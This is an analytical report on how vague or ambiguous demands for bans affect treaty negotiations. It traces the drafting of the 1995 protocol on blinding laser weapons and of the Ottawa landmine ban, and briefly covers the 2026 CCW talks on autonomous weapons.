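# How vague demands for bans affect negotiations over new technologies

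## What a demand for a ban can leave undefined

Campaigns to ban a technology usually begin before anyone has settled exactly what the ban would cover. Activists, scientists and governments have made such demands about landmines, cluster bombs, human cloning, weapons that pick their own targets and, since 2023, the most advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these demands led to treaties within a few years, while others led to long talks about what their terms meant.

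A final rule can end up far from the original demand, as happened with blinding lasers. In August 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over the laws of war, proposed a treaty rule that began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." The rule that states adopted in Vienna in October 1995 forbids only using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and handing them to anyone else. It does not forbid making them, and it does not cover blinding someone as a side effect of using a laser rangefinder. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) traces the phrase "specifically designed" to a policy that the US Department of Defense announced three weeks before the conference opened. In January 1995 the United States had been the only delegation to oppose having such a rule at all.

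Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the talks, still considers the ban a major achievement, because no treaty since 1868 had prohibited a weapon before armies used it in battle. But a government that had resisted the ban supplied its definition, which left out much of what the Red Cross wanted. The outcome is consistent with two opposite views of how vague demands affect negotiations.

On one view, vague demands for a ban help negotiations because people who disagree about details can support the same demand, and governments can later trade concessions on those details. Landmines are the usual example. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, note that states agreed to ban them first and defined them later. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) credits the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions partly to governments endorsing a shared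 goal before they negotiated any text, so that they could argue about details without reopening debate about the goal.

Horowitz and Macdonald argue that vagueness hinders negotiations over autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a person choosing each one. Some guided missiles arguably do this already, but the British government reserved the term for machines with advanced cognitive abilities. A minister who wants to dismiss a call to ban "killer robots" can therefore say either that the ban would outlaw weapons already in service or that it concerns machines nobody has built. Someone must also eventually write the definition, and the governments that know the technology best tend to arrive with a draft. These governments are often the least keen on a ban. If no draft prevails, the talks can stall over what they are meant to cover.

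It is hard to judge between these views from any single case, because many other things affect whether a ban succeeds. In *The Time Is Now*, a 2007 survey of weapons treaties since the 1860s, Docherty finds that one or more of three conditions lay behind them: documented harm, widespread public concern and a decline in the weapon's military usefulness. These don't include a clear definition. Horowitz and Macdonald do count it as a condition, but they suspect that military usefulness matters more. So the outcome of a vague demand may depend simply on whether armies still want the weapon.

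### Vague, broad and ambiguous

Critics call a demand "vague" when they mean quite different things by it, and the remedies differ too.

A vague demand leaves open which things or acts it covers. In February 2007 a group of governments meeting in Oslo committed themselves to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives. The phrase could cover all of them, or only the old models that leave the most unexploded bomblets behind. A delegate could sign with either meaning in mind, and 46 of the 49 states present did sign. The countries at the meeting included some that made, stored or had used the weapon.

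A broad demand covers a lot but is clear about what it covers. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans every state that joins from developing, testing, making, storing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states declined to attend the negotiations. They understood what the treaty would cover, and a tighter definition would not have changed their decision.

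Ambiguous wording can be read in two or more ways, so each side can claim its own reading. The word "specifically" in the rule on blinding lasers nearly became an example. American delegates took it to cover any weapon with blinding as one of its functions. The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have allowed a blinding laser that also jammed gun sights. The British preferred "primarily". The ICRC objected that a prohibition should not depend on such a word, and the delegates agreed to spell out the American meaning, the strictest of the three.

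### The parts of a demand

A demand for a ban can leave several separate decisions open. The first is what the ban covers, which is often difficult to decide for the newest version of a technology. By 2007 the United States had a few cluster weapons whose bomblets steered themselves towards tanks and destroyed themselves if they missed. According to Docherty, some commentators thought that these did not count as cluster weapons.

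A ban can also cover research, development, production, possession, transfer or use, but slogans rarely distinguish between these acts. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas but not its possession. In 1988 Iraqi forces used nerve agents against Kurds at Halabja, and the outrage helped to produce the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which also covers stockpiles. States sometimes leave an act out on purpose. Ten states wanted the laser rule to cover production, but four refused because checking compliance would have required inspections, which there was no time to negotiate.

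A threshold defines how much is too much. In 1907, governments at The Hague banned unanchored sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. Even a numerical threshold can leave a ban vague if measurements differ. In the 2000s, several governments proposed banning cluster munitions unless fewer than 1 percent of their bomblets failed to explode. Official US figures for the failure rate of one widely used American type ranged from 3 to 16 percent.

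A ban can exempt particular uses or users. For example, the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines lets states keep a small number of mines to train the people who clear them.

Last, a demand may need an exit condition, the test that must be met before a pause or prohibition ends. In 1899 governments banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, so no test was needed. Modern weapons treaties have no end date, and campaigners against mines or lasers never had to think about how a ban would end. People who call for a pause do need an exit condition, because a pause without one is hard to tell from a permanent ban.

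### Ways of drawing the line

Drafters have a few standard methods for turning such demands into law. One is a purpose test, which asks what a thing was designed to do. The laser rule works this way, and it appeals to governments because armies can keep their rangefinders, even if those might harm eyes. The test's weakness is that a thing can do the same damage as a banned weapon without sharing its purpose. Unexploded cluster bomblets lie in fields and kill people who disturb them, much as landmines do. But the 1997 treaty defines a mine as a device designed to go off when a person comes near or touches it, and a bomblet that failed to explode on landing was designed differently. A committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's bombing campaign there concluded that such duds were not legally the same as landmines.

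An effects test judges a weapon by the harm it does, regardless of what its designer intended. Goldblat explains in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* that a 1980 protocol prohibits any weapon whose "primary effect" is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. Oslo's "unacceptable harm" was also an effects test, though it included no measure of what was acceptable. Campaigns naturally focus on effects, because effects make people angry. Effects are harder to use against a technology that has not yet hurt anyone, because opponents can dispute a forecast of harm.

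An exclusion list starts with a general ban and then exempts specific types that meet set criteria. A government that wants to keep its own model therefore has to argue for an exception, whereas under a purpose test or an effects test, campaigners have to show that the model should be banned. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses an exclusion list.

### Who gets to define it, and when

People can define what a demand for a ban left open at four stages. The first is the public campaign, which has little room for detailed terms. In 1995, Human Rights Watch's demand was about as long as "Blinding laser weapons must be banned."

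The next step is the negotiating mandate, the decision that opens formal talks and sets what they are to produce. For many weapons, states would seek one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and now has 128 member states. The CCW itself contains mostly general provisions. The rules on particular kinds of weapons are in separate protocols, and states can add new ones, such as Protocol IV, the laser rule of 1995. Groups of government experts do the preparatory work, and a review conference every few years decides what to do with it.

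The CCW decides by consensus. A 2005 UN legal opinion defined that as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so in practice one state can stop a proposal that all the others support. The rule also applies to procedure. In March 2022, Russia refused to approve the agenda of a five-day meeting on autonomous weapons, and the dispute took up two of the days.

States can reach agreement by consensus, as they did on Protocol IV in the CCW once Washington had changed its mind, but the rule gives the most reluctant government a say over every word, including the words of the mandate. In November 2026 a review conference considered whether to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding agreement or open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on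 autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft was weakened over the last night. "Protocol" became "instrument", and at about half past three in the morning "negotiate" became "elaborate", because Russia would not accept the stronger verb. The expert group's previous task, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) quoted it that summer, had been to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Its new task is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument is to be binding.

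Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording like this, which negotiators leave ambiguous on purpose so that parties who disagree can accept the same document. Supporters of a treaty can read "instrument" as a future protocol, and Washington and Moscow can read it as a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that the same wording lacked a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The dispute over binding rules remains unresolved and will return when the drafting ends. Only a comparison of cases can show whether postponing such disputes tends to help.

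The Oslo mandate of 2007 was vague about which cluster munitions it meant, but it clearly required the talks to produce a legally binding ban by the end of 2008. The CCW mandate, by contrast, is vague about what the talks must produce. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of vagueness to have the same effect.

Oslo was possible because governments that want a treaty can leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves. Canada started such a process for landmines in 1996, and Norway did so for cluster munitions a decade later. In both, a state had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban before it could take full part in the final negotiations, and the rules allowed decisions on substance by a two-thirds majority. Neither conference used that power, presumably because the possibility of a vote was enough to discourage states from holding out. A similar rule did matter for the nuclear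 ban, which went through the UN General Assembly. One state voted against the final text and one abstained, and under consensus the single objection would have blocked it.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, recommends negotiating outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and thinks this produces stronger law. The drawback is that some states don't join, and in 2022, 33 states were outside the landmine treaty, including China, Russia and the United States. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that campaigners against mines and cluster munitions still moved elsewhere after one failed attempt each in the CCW. The campaign on autonomous weapons had stayed for two rounds of review conferences when that article appeared, and it stayed for a third in November 2026.

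The third stage is the treaty text, where qualifiers can weaken even a firm mandate. Docherty complains that the CCW's protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions is full of phrases such as "as far as feasible", which let each government judge its own effort.

Governments keep interpreting a ban after its text is written. Once the laser protocol was drafted, several delegations put on record that they understood it to ban blinding as a method of warfare. The Red Cross had failed to get a sentence saying so into the text.

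To compare bans on different technologies, one has to put the same questions to each:

- What did campaigners ask for, and did they leave open the object, the acts, the threshold, the exceptions or the way out?
- Was the difficulty that people could not tell what the demand covered, that they could tell and disliked it, or that they read the same words differently?
- Who wrote the definition that ended up in the law, at which stage, and had they wanted a ban in the first place?
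- Could one state block the result, or could a majority go ahead without it?
- Which acts did the final text prohibit, and which of the governments that mattered signed it?
- Would the opponents have accepted a precise version of the same demand?

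## Blinding laser weapons

Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s, at first to measure the distance to a target. The beam can injure anyone who looks into it, because the eye focuses the light onto the retina, and binoculars or a gun sight make the injury worse. In the 1970s American companies began to develop lasers as weapons. The US Army described these as devices for disrupting enemy sights and sensors. But a beam aimed at a soldier's binoculars reaches the eye before it damages the lenses, as Peters explains in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Much of the argument over the ban's wording was about whether such a laser is a weapon against equipment or against people.

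### A weapon most governments had not heard of

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland took a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments meet the Red Cross societies. The draft noted that using lasers to blind people "may be considered already prohibited under existing international law". A few states with an interest in such weapons objected. Most others said little because, as Doswald-Beck recalls, they thought the weapons were science fiction. In the end, the conference asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised lasers at the UN General Assembly that autumn and again in 1987, and met the same indifference.

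The ICRC then began to search military journals for signs that anyone was building these weapons. It found enough evidence to call four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, in June 1989, laser specialists, soldiers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether armies were likely to make blinding lasers in significant numbers and whether using them would break existing law. They recommended more study. A second meeting, in mid-1990, examined the technology and the medical questions.

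The ICRC held the third meeting, in November 1990, to answer governments that said it was better to be blinded than killed. The participants compared blindness with other war wounds. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. Peters adds that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, so most victims of a blinding laser would not otherwise have died. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting, in April 1991, in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether the old rule against causing unnecessary suffering already covered blinding, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol.

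Governments were harder to persuade. According to Doswald-Beck, many saw no urgency in a problem that did not yet exist, and many disliked on principle adding to the laws of war. Officials readily accepted limits on harm to civilians but found it odd to limit what soldiers may do to each other in battle. It was also hard to object to lasers under humanitarian law because they are accurate and do not kill.

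The opportunity came in 1993, when France asked for the first review conference of the CCW so that states could tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed hard for the request to leave room for other subjects, and got a phrase about "existing or future Protocols" that did not mention lasers. The governmental experts who prepared the conference met four times, and did not hold a session on lasers until the third meeting, in August 1994.

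The ICRC campaigned over the following months. The cover of its eight-page brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Medical Association and veterans' groups joined the call for a ban, and supporters got a sentence about lasers into resolutions on landmines by the European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity. Twelve countries had spoken in favour of a ban in August 1994. By January 1995 there were 25, and Arkin counts 37 by the time negotiators met in Vienna that September.

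### Five versions of the rule

Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a text to the August 1994 meeting. Sweden's would have prohibited using lasers against people "with the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their sight. The ICRC's text did not mention intention, which is hard to prove. Its first sentence banned blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the means, and its second banned using laser weapons against eyesight.

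The ICRC's demand was broad but not especially vague, as this report uses those terms, because several governments understood it well enough to refuse it. At an informal meeting in January 1995, they said they could accept a ban on blinding people with lasers but not a ban on blinding that specified no weapon. The chairman then drafted a compromise. One article prohibited using laser beams to blind people permanently as a method of warfare, another prohibited weapons "primarily designed" to blind, and a third exempted blinding that happened as a side effect of legitimate use. Square brackets marked wording that delegates had not agreed on, such as "produce and".

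The table lists these three texts and the two that followed. It shows whether, under each text, an army could order its soldiers to aim their rangefinders at enemy soldiers' eyes, and whether a factory could keep making blinding lasers.

| Text | What it would have banned | Does it stop an army from blinding with rangefinders? | Does it stop manufacture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, August 1994 | Using a laser against people with the aim or expected result of seriously damaging their sight | Yes | No |
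| ICRC, August 1994 | Blinding as a method of warfare; using laser weapons against eyesight | Yes | No |
| Chairman's draft, January 1995 | Using laser beams to blind people permanently as a method of warfare; using weapons "primarily designed" to blind | Yes | Undecided |
| Pentagon policy, 1 September 1995 | Using lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently | No | No |
| Protocol IV, October 1995 | Using or transferring laser weapons that have permanent blinding of the naked eye as a combat function | Only indirectly, through a duty to take precautions | No |

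The first two texts would have banned the act of blinding people with lasers, whichever of an army's lasers was used. The chairman kept that ban and added a purpose test, which covers only lasers that their makers intended for blinding. By September only the purpose test was left, and the best evidence of a laser's intended purpose comes from its makers.

The US delegation opposed the January draft even though it contained the exemption for side effects. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, told the meeting that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". France and Britain accepted the idea of a protocol but thought the exemption too weak to protect soldiers who blinded someone by accident.

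### How Washington changed its position

In 1988 the US Army's lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful and "more humane" than the injuries other weapons cause. In February 1995 President Clinton turned down a request from three members of Congress to support a ban, saying it would divert attention from landmines. Peters, who attended the treaty talks for Human Rights Watch, finds this unconvincing because the same three were leaders of the campaign against landmines.

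That spring a Chinese state company, Norinco, showed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. In its sales leaflet, the company claimed the device could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Until then, some governments had thought of blinding lasers as a distant prospect.

Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons*, published in May 1995, was the first public account of ten American laser weapon programmes. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had told Congress that there were only two. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M-16 rifle and was close to full production. Human Rights Watch had obtained the Army's legal review of the LCMS, according to which the beam could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The Pentagon replied that it had no lasers "designed or intended primarily" to blind people permanently. This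 was probably true in the narrow sense. The Army had argued in its review that even a ban on weapons meant solely to blind would not cover the LCMS, because its primary effect was on optical devices and any injury to people was "ancillary".

Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, press comment on it and the ICRC's lobbying with setting off a high-level review inside the Pentagon. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary, William Perry, on 31 July, asking for a policy against using lasers to blind. Arkin describes the debate inside the department that summer as intense and often emotional.

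Perry announced the new policy on 1 September. The department now prohibited "the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to prohibit such weapons. "Unenhanced" vision meant the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses. In the rest of the statement, the department mostly defended other military lasers and promised to reduce accidental eye injuries "through training and doctrine".

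The day before, the Army had signed a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training units. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which appeared that month, welcomed the change of policy but concluded that the statement seemed "crafted so as to protect the LCMS". The policy covered only unenhanced vision, so it did not protect soldiers looking through binoculars. Human Rights Watch proposed instead to ban all weapons that use the laser beam itself to do the damage, but not lasers that only help another weapon find its target. That definition was reasonably precise, and it would have covered the LCMS. Campaigners therefore had their own definition before the talks opened, but no government with a veto had adopted it.

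It is difficult to separate the campaign's effect from that of the generals' lack of interest. Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a tactic. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The weapon needed a clear line of sight, and the soldier who fired it could not easily tell whether it had hit anyone. Norinco's leaflet had also shown that the United States would not be the only country to own it. These were reasons to give up the weapon however the demand for a ban was worded. But generals had disliked or ignored these programmes for years without stopping them, and the review began only after the publicity.

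### The bargain in Vienna

The review conference opened on 25 September 1995. It dealt mainly with mines, and those talks ended in deadlock. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the laser committee, set aside four half-day sessions for the new protocol. The conference worked by consensus, which gave the United States a veto.

The delegates defined the weapon by starting from the American phrase and adding that blinding need be only "one of their combat functions", so the definition also covered weapons with a second purpose. This was a gain for the ICRC, because the Army had relied on the second purpose to defend the LCMS. Late in the talks, Austria got a ban on transfers added, despite the doubts of several states that thought the rules on use were hard enough to agree on.

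The dispute over a general rule against blinding was much harder to settle. The chairman's draft was meant to stop soldiers from misusing ordinary lasers. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face a war crimes charge, and Britain said it would have to restrict its use of rangefinders. The German delegation replied that governments should worry more about potential victims than about potential war criminals. It proposed a text that banned only orders to blind. The Chinese delegation thought this too weak, because a soldier could still blind people on his own initiative.

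The Americans also rejected the phrase "method of warfare" as ambiguous, though most states would have accepted it. Peters points out that the phrase appears in many treaties, including a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that has a section on "methods and means of warfare". According to Doswald-Beck, the United States had run into trouble with the phrase under the Chemical Weapons Convention and did not want it in any further treaty. The United States was therefore less worried about what the phrase meant for lasers than about what it might commit the country to elsewhere.

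For the session of 3 October, Hoffmann proposed a text that borrowed Perry's promise about training. A small group under a Bulgarian diplomat reworked it. Sweden found the result too loose and asked a few delegations to stay on that evening. They came back with a rule that states must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently, including by training their soldiers. In the same talks someone added a phrase to the exemption for side effects, so that it covered "laser systems used against optical equipment". Doswald-Beck believes that some delegations asked for this in exchange for accepting the rule on precautions. The group told the others that no other wording was possible. When the committee met on 5 October, nobody contested the text, although fifteen states said they had wanted a stricter protocol.

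Outsiders know little about that evening. Doswald-Beck, who took part in the conference, writes that she cannot say how the final wording came about. W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, also published an account of the negotiations, which partly differs from hers according to *Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1998).

The delegates also had to define blindness. Austria proposed a threshold from the World Health Organization's classification, vision worse than 20/200, which means a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. The United States proposed 20/400, which would have counted fewer injuries as blindness. John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, told delegates that neither figure was suitable because the scale measures blur, as from a cataract, while a laser destroys patches of the retina. He recommended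 describing what the victim could no longer do. A few delegations insisted on a number so that they could establish whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers also needed a number.

The final text has both. Article 4 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) defines permanent blindness as an "irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision" that is seriously disabling. The disability is serious if the victim's sight, tested with both eyes together, is worse than 20/200 on the Snellen scale, which is used on opticians' letter charts. On a literal reading, a soldier who lost the sight of one eye would not count as blinded. The definition also leaves out loss of the field of vision, though the delegates recorded that they might return to it. Still, they chose the wider of the two figures, so the United States did not write every part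 of the definition.

### What the ban stopped

On 5 October, the day the committee finished its work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Army to end the LCMS programme. The full conference adopted the protocol eight days later. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, the Army had spent $23 million on the weapon and was due to spend $17 million more. Under the whole programme, it would have bought about 2,500 units for $275 million. Human Rights Watch cites estimates that the United States had by then spent over $400 million on laser weapons of this kind without fully fielding one.

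Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon gave two sorts of reasons for the cancellation. He said that the LCMS "did not fit in under the proscription against blinding lasers" and that Perry wanted to set an example. He also said that the weapon had little real value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. The second explanation makes the first less impressive, since the Army could easily do without the weapon. Clinton later told the Senate that blinding lasers "are not needed by our military forces" (U.S. Senate, *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention*, 1997).

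Even so, the United States gave up more than the text clearly required. An army lawyer could have argued that the LCMS was exempt as a system "used against optical equipment". Doswald-Beck thinks this argument would fail for binoculars, since the injury to the person holding them is deliberate and direct, not a side effect. Arkin reads the same clause as a loophole that limits the ban to attacks on the naked eye. The wording supports both readings, so each side could adopt the one it preferred.

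In a memorandum of 1 November 1995, Army lawyers read the protocol even more narrowly, writing that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers and that blinding an individual remained legal. Two members of Congress, Patrick Leahy and Lane Evans, complained to Perry that this would make the protocol meaningless. Perry rejected the Army's reading in May 1996 and added that, although the protocol allowed production, he had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". The officials who had narrowed the treaty text thus stopped their own lawyers from narrowing it further, in a dispute that the text alone would not have settled.

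The narrow definition also protected the other lasers of the governments that had resisted the ban. Warren Christopher, the Secretary of State, recommended the protocol to Clinton partly because it "clarifies the legitimacy of other types of battlefield lasers". A general ban on blinding would have cast doubt on those lasers, and it would almost certainly have failed under the consensus rule. The campaigners' broad demand had won them a place on the agenda and the support of a public that found the weapon repellent. The purpose test made it possible for the United States and Britain to agree, but it meant giving up the general rule that most delegations wanted. None of this required the demand to be vague, though precision alone would not have persuaded the Americans in January 1995, when they opposed any protocol.

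### Dazzlers and the protocol today

The word "permanent" left dazzlers outside the ban. These lasers temporarily overwhelm a person's sight, and armies and police forces have wanted them for crowds, checkpoints and peacekeeping. Marshall had warned that a laser strong enough to dazzle at the far end of its range would cause permanent blindness closer in. A purpose test deals badly with such a device, because its makers can truthfully say that they designed it to dazzle.

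The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. The day before, Human Rights Watch published a letter to Perry's successor, William Cohen, listing nine American programmes and warning of "blinding laser weapons in disguise". It suspected that the Pentagon was converting some of the weapons it had been developing before 1995, including the LCMS, into dazzlers. It asked Cohen to explain where the line lay between dazzling and blinding lasers. It also cited a 1996 US intelligence report, according to which Russia led the world in blinding lasers and Jordan had imported a dazzler.

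Carnahan and Robertson (1996), in *The Protocol On “Blinding Laser Weapons”*, predicted that the new rule would end sales material like Norinco's. The 1998 *Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* called that prediction more disturbing than the advertisement itself, presumably because a company could change its advertising and still sell the same laser.

The United States continued to develop dazzlers. In 2006 the Army's legal journal, The Army Lawyer, published an article titled "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons", and an Air Force laboratory built a prototype rifle meant to dazzle people temporarily. The protocol did not forbid the research or the rifle.

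The fear that dazzlers would make the ban meaningless has not come true, as far as the public record shows. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum, says that blinding lasers had never been produced or used in armed conflict, even by states outside the protocol, and that the stigma of the ban may have helped. Human Rights Watch was then promoting the laser ban as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, so it had reason to present the laser ban as a success. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because an army that had lost interest in blinding lasers would not have used them even without a treaty.

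The United States joined Protocol IV only in January 2009, twelve years after Clinton asked the Senate to approve it. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 111 of the convention's 128 member states as having accepted the protocol by March 2025.

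## Anti-personnel landmines

Landmine talks in Vienna ended in deadlock in 1995. Delegates resumed them in Geneva and, on 3 May 1996, adopted a revised CCW protocol that restricted mines without banning them. Sixteen months later, about 90 governments meeting outside the CCW adopted a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines completely.

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when someone steps on or touches it. Some cost as little as five dollars, and they go on killing for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s the US State Department estimated that mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year.

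### What the campaign asked for

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) began in 1992 and by 1997 had more than 1,000 member organisations in 54 countries. In June 1997 its coordinator, Jody Williams, described its aim as "a true ban treaty, without exceptions, reservations or loopholes" (Wurst, *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*).

The campaign's demand settled most of the questions that a call for a ban can leave open. The ban was to be permanent, cover use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and exempt nobody. The demand was less exact about the weapon. The CCW's original mine protocol of 1980 did not separately define anti-personnel mines, so for its first four years the campaign asked governments to ban something the law had not defined.

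The vagueness hardly mattered for most mines, since everyone could recognise a device made to blow off the foot of whoever stepped on it. The demand was broad, and it was vague only about anti-tank mines, which can also kill people on foot. The campaign's name, taken literally, covers these too. Stephen Goose, who chaired the steering committee of the American branch, called them the "functional equivalent" of anti-personnel mines, but the treaty that the campaign was lobbying for did not ban them.

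By early 1997 the campaigners had moved from slogans to writing a model treaty, parts of which were included in the official draft. They also objected to the word "primarily" in the CCW's new definition of an anti-personnel mine.

### "Primarily designed"

Under the 1996 protocol, a mine counted as anti-personnel only if it was "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near or touched it. The word "primarily" made this definition easy to escape. Hungary's CVP 1 Dual Purpose mine, for example, had a variable pressure fuze, presumably so that soldiers could set it for vehicles or for people. Its owner could call it primarily an anti-tank mine and so avoid the restrictions on anti-personnel mines. Naidoo and McMillin (1997) point out in *Towards Ottawa* that the same reasoning protected systems that combine anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, because their main purpose is to destroy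 tanks. Goose mentioned a British anti-personnel mine that the government had reclassified as a "runway denial mine".

Some governments that accepted "primarily" claimed to mean something much narrower by it. When the conference adopted the protocol, Germany and more than 20 other delegations put on record that the word referred to vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, triggers that set off a mine when an enemy soldier tries to lift or disarm it. Maslen and Herby (1998) add in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that even some states that wanted to keep the wording admitted it was ambiguous. Both men represented the ICRC at the later treaty talks, and the ICRC had opposed the word from the start.

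The Canadian government, disappointed with the Geneva result, invited sympathetic states to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the conference, the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Only about 50 governments had declared their support for a ban by then.

A few weeks later, Austria circulated a draft treaty that still contained the Geneva definition. When 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, they were about evenly split over whether to keep that wording. The ICRC and the ICBL pressed them to delete "primarily". More of the states driving the process came to agree, and Austria dropped the word from its second draft, dated 14 March 1997. In its place, Austria wrote out what Germany and the others had said the word meant, that a vehicle mine with an anti-handling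 device does not become an anti-personnel mine "as a result of being so equipped". The new text kept the exemption that defenders of the old wording had asked for, but removed a word that could have exempted other mines. According to Wurst, many governments would have left the process if the draft had banned anti-tank mines.

The drafting history only partly supports the usual account, which Horowitz and Macdonald also give, that states agreed to ban landmines first and defined them later. That account fits the 50 or so early supporters, but a nearly final definition existed only five months after Axworthy's invitation. In June 1997, 97 states signed a declaration in favour of a ban at a Brussels meeting called to send Austria's third draft on to the final negotiations. These states could read the definition before they committed themselves, and Sweden and Britain remarked that they might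 want to return to it. Austria, which wrote the definition, also wanted the ban and had given up its own anti-personnel mines the year before.

### The American amendments

The final conference opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, the best-known supporter of a ban. Governments that had not endorsed the Brussels declaration could attend only as observers. The United States had only observed since the first Ottawa meeting, but on 18 August it announced that it would negotiate. Holly Burkhalter, who coordinated the US campaign against mines, wrote in a brief for the Institute for Policy Studies that the Americans proposed five changes and would sign only if all five were accepted.

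| What the US sought | What it would have allowed | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| An exception for Korea | Mines in support of a UN command where an armistice is in force | No exception for any place |
| An exemption for "mixed" systems | Anti-personnel mines scattered from the same canister as anti-tank mines | A ban on the anti-personnel part |
| An optional nine-year delay | Putting off some duties, so that stocks could stay in Korea | No general delay, but four years to destroy stocks |
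| An easier way out | Leaving the treaty after being attacked | Six months' notice, and no exit in the middle of a war |
| A right to make reservations | Signing while opting out of particular articles | No reservations |

President Clinton presented only two of these as essential when he announced on 17 September that he would not sign. He wanted time to find substitutes for the mines in Korea, where 37,000 American troops and their allies faced a North Korean army of a million, and he wanted to keep the mixed systems, which had timers that destroyed the mines or switched them off after a battle. Clinton complained that the treaty would ban American anti-tank weapons while "other nations' antitank systems are explicitly permitted".

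The US objection had some merit. European armies protected their anti-tank mines with triggers fixed to the mines, which the definition exempted. The Americans protected theirs by scattering anti-personnel mines around them. To get the same exemption, the US delegation proposed that an anti-handling device could be "near" the mine instead of attached to it. Nobody could say how near, and *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) quotes one negotiator comparing the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The two methods also differed in practice, because an anti-personnel mine lying beside an anti-tank mine will still kill a farmer who steps on it without touching the anti-tank mine.

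### Why the other governments refused

The voting rule helps explain why the American proposals failed. The chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote, but Austria's text was already before the conference, and anyone who wanted to change it needed a two-thirds majority. African states made up about a third of the full participants and included some of the most heavily mined countries in the world, such as Angola and Mozambique. Velin writes that together they had enough votes to block any concession to Washington. The Americans withdrew their proposals on the last working day rather than force a vote they expected to lose.

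Many delegates also saw little to gain from weakening the text. Russia and China were not going to sign any clear ban, so a weaker one would have added at most one signature, that of the United States. The Americans had joined very late, and their demands hardly changed. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton late one night to discuss dropping all of those demands except a long delay, which angered the ICBL and the firmest supporters of a ban. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American demands.

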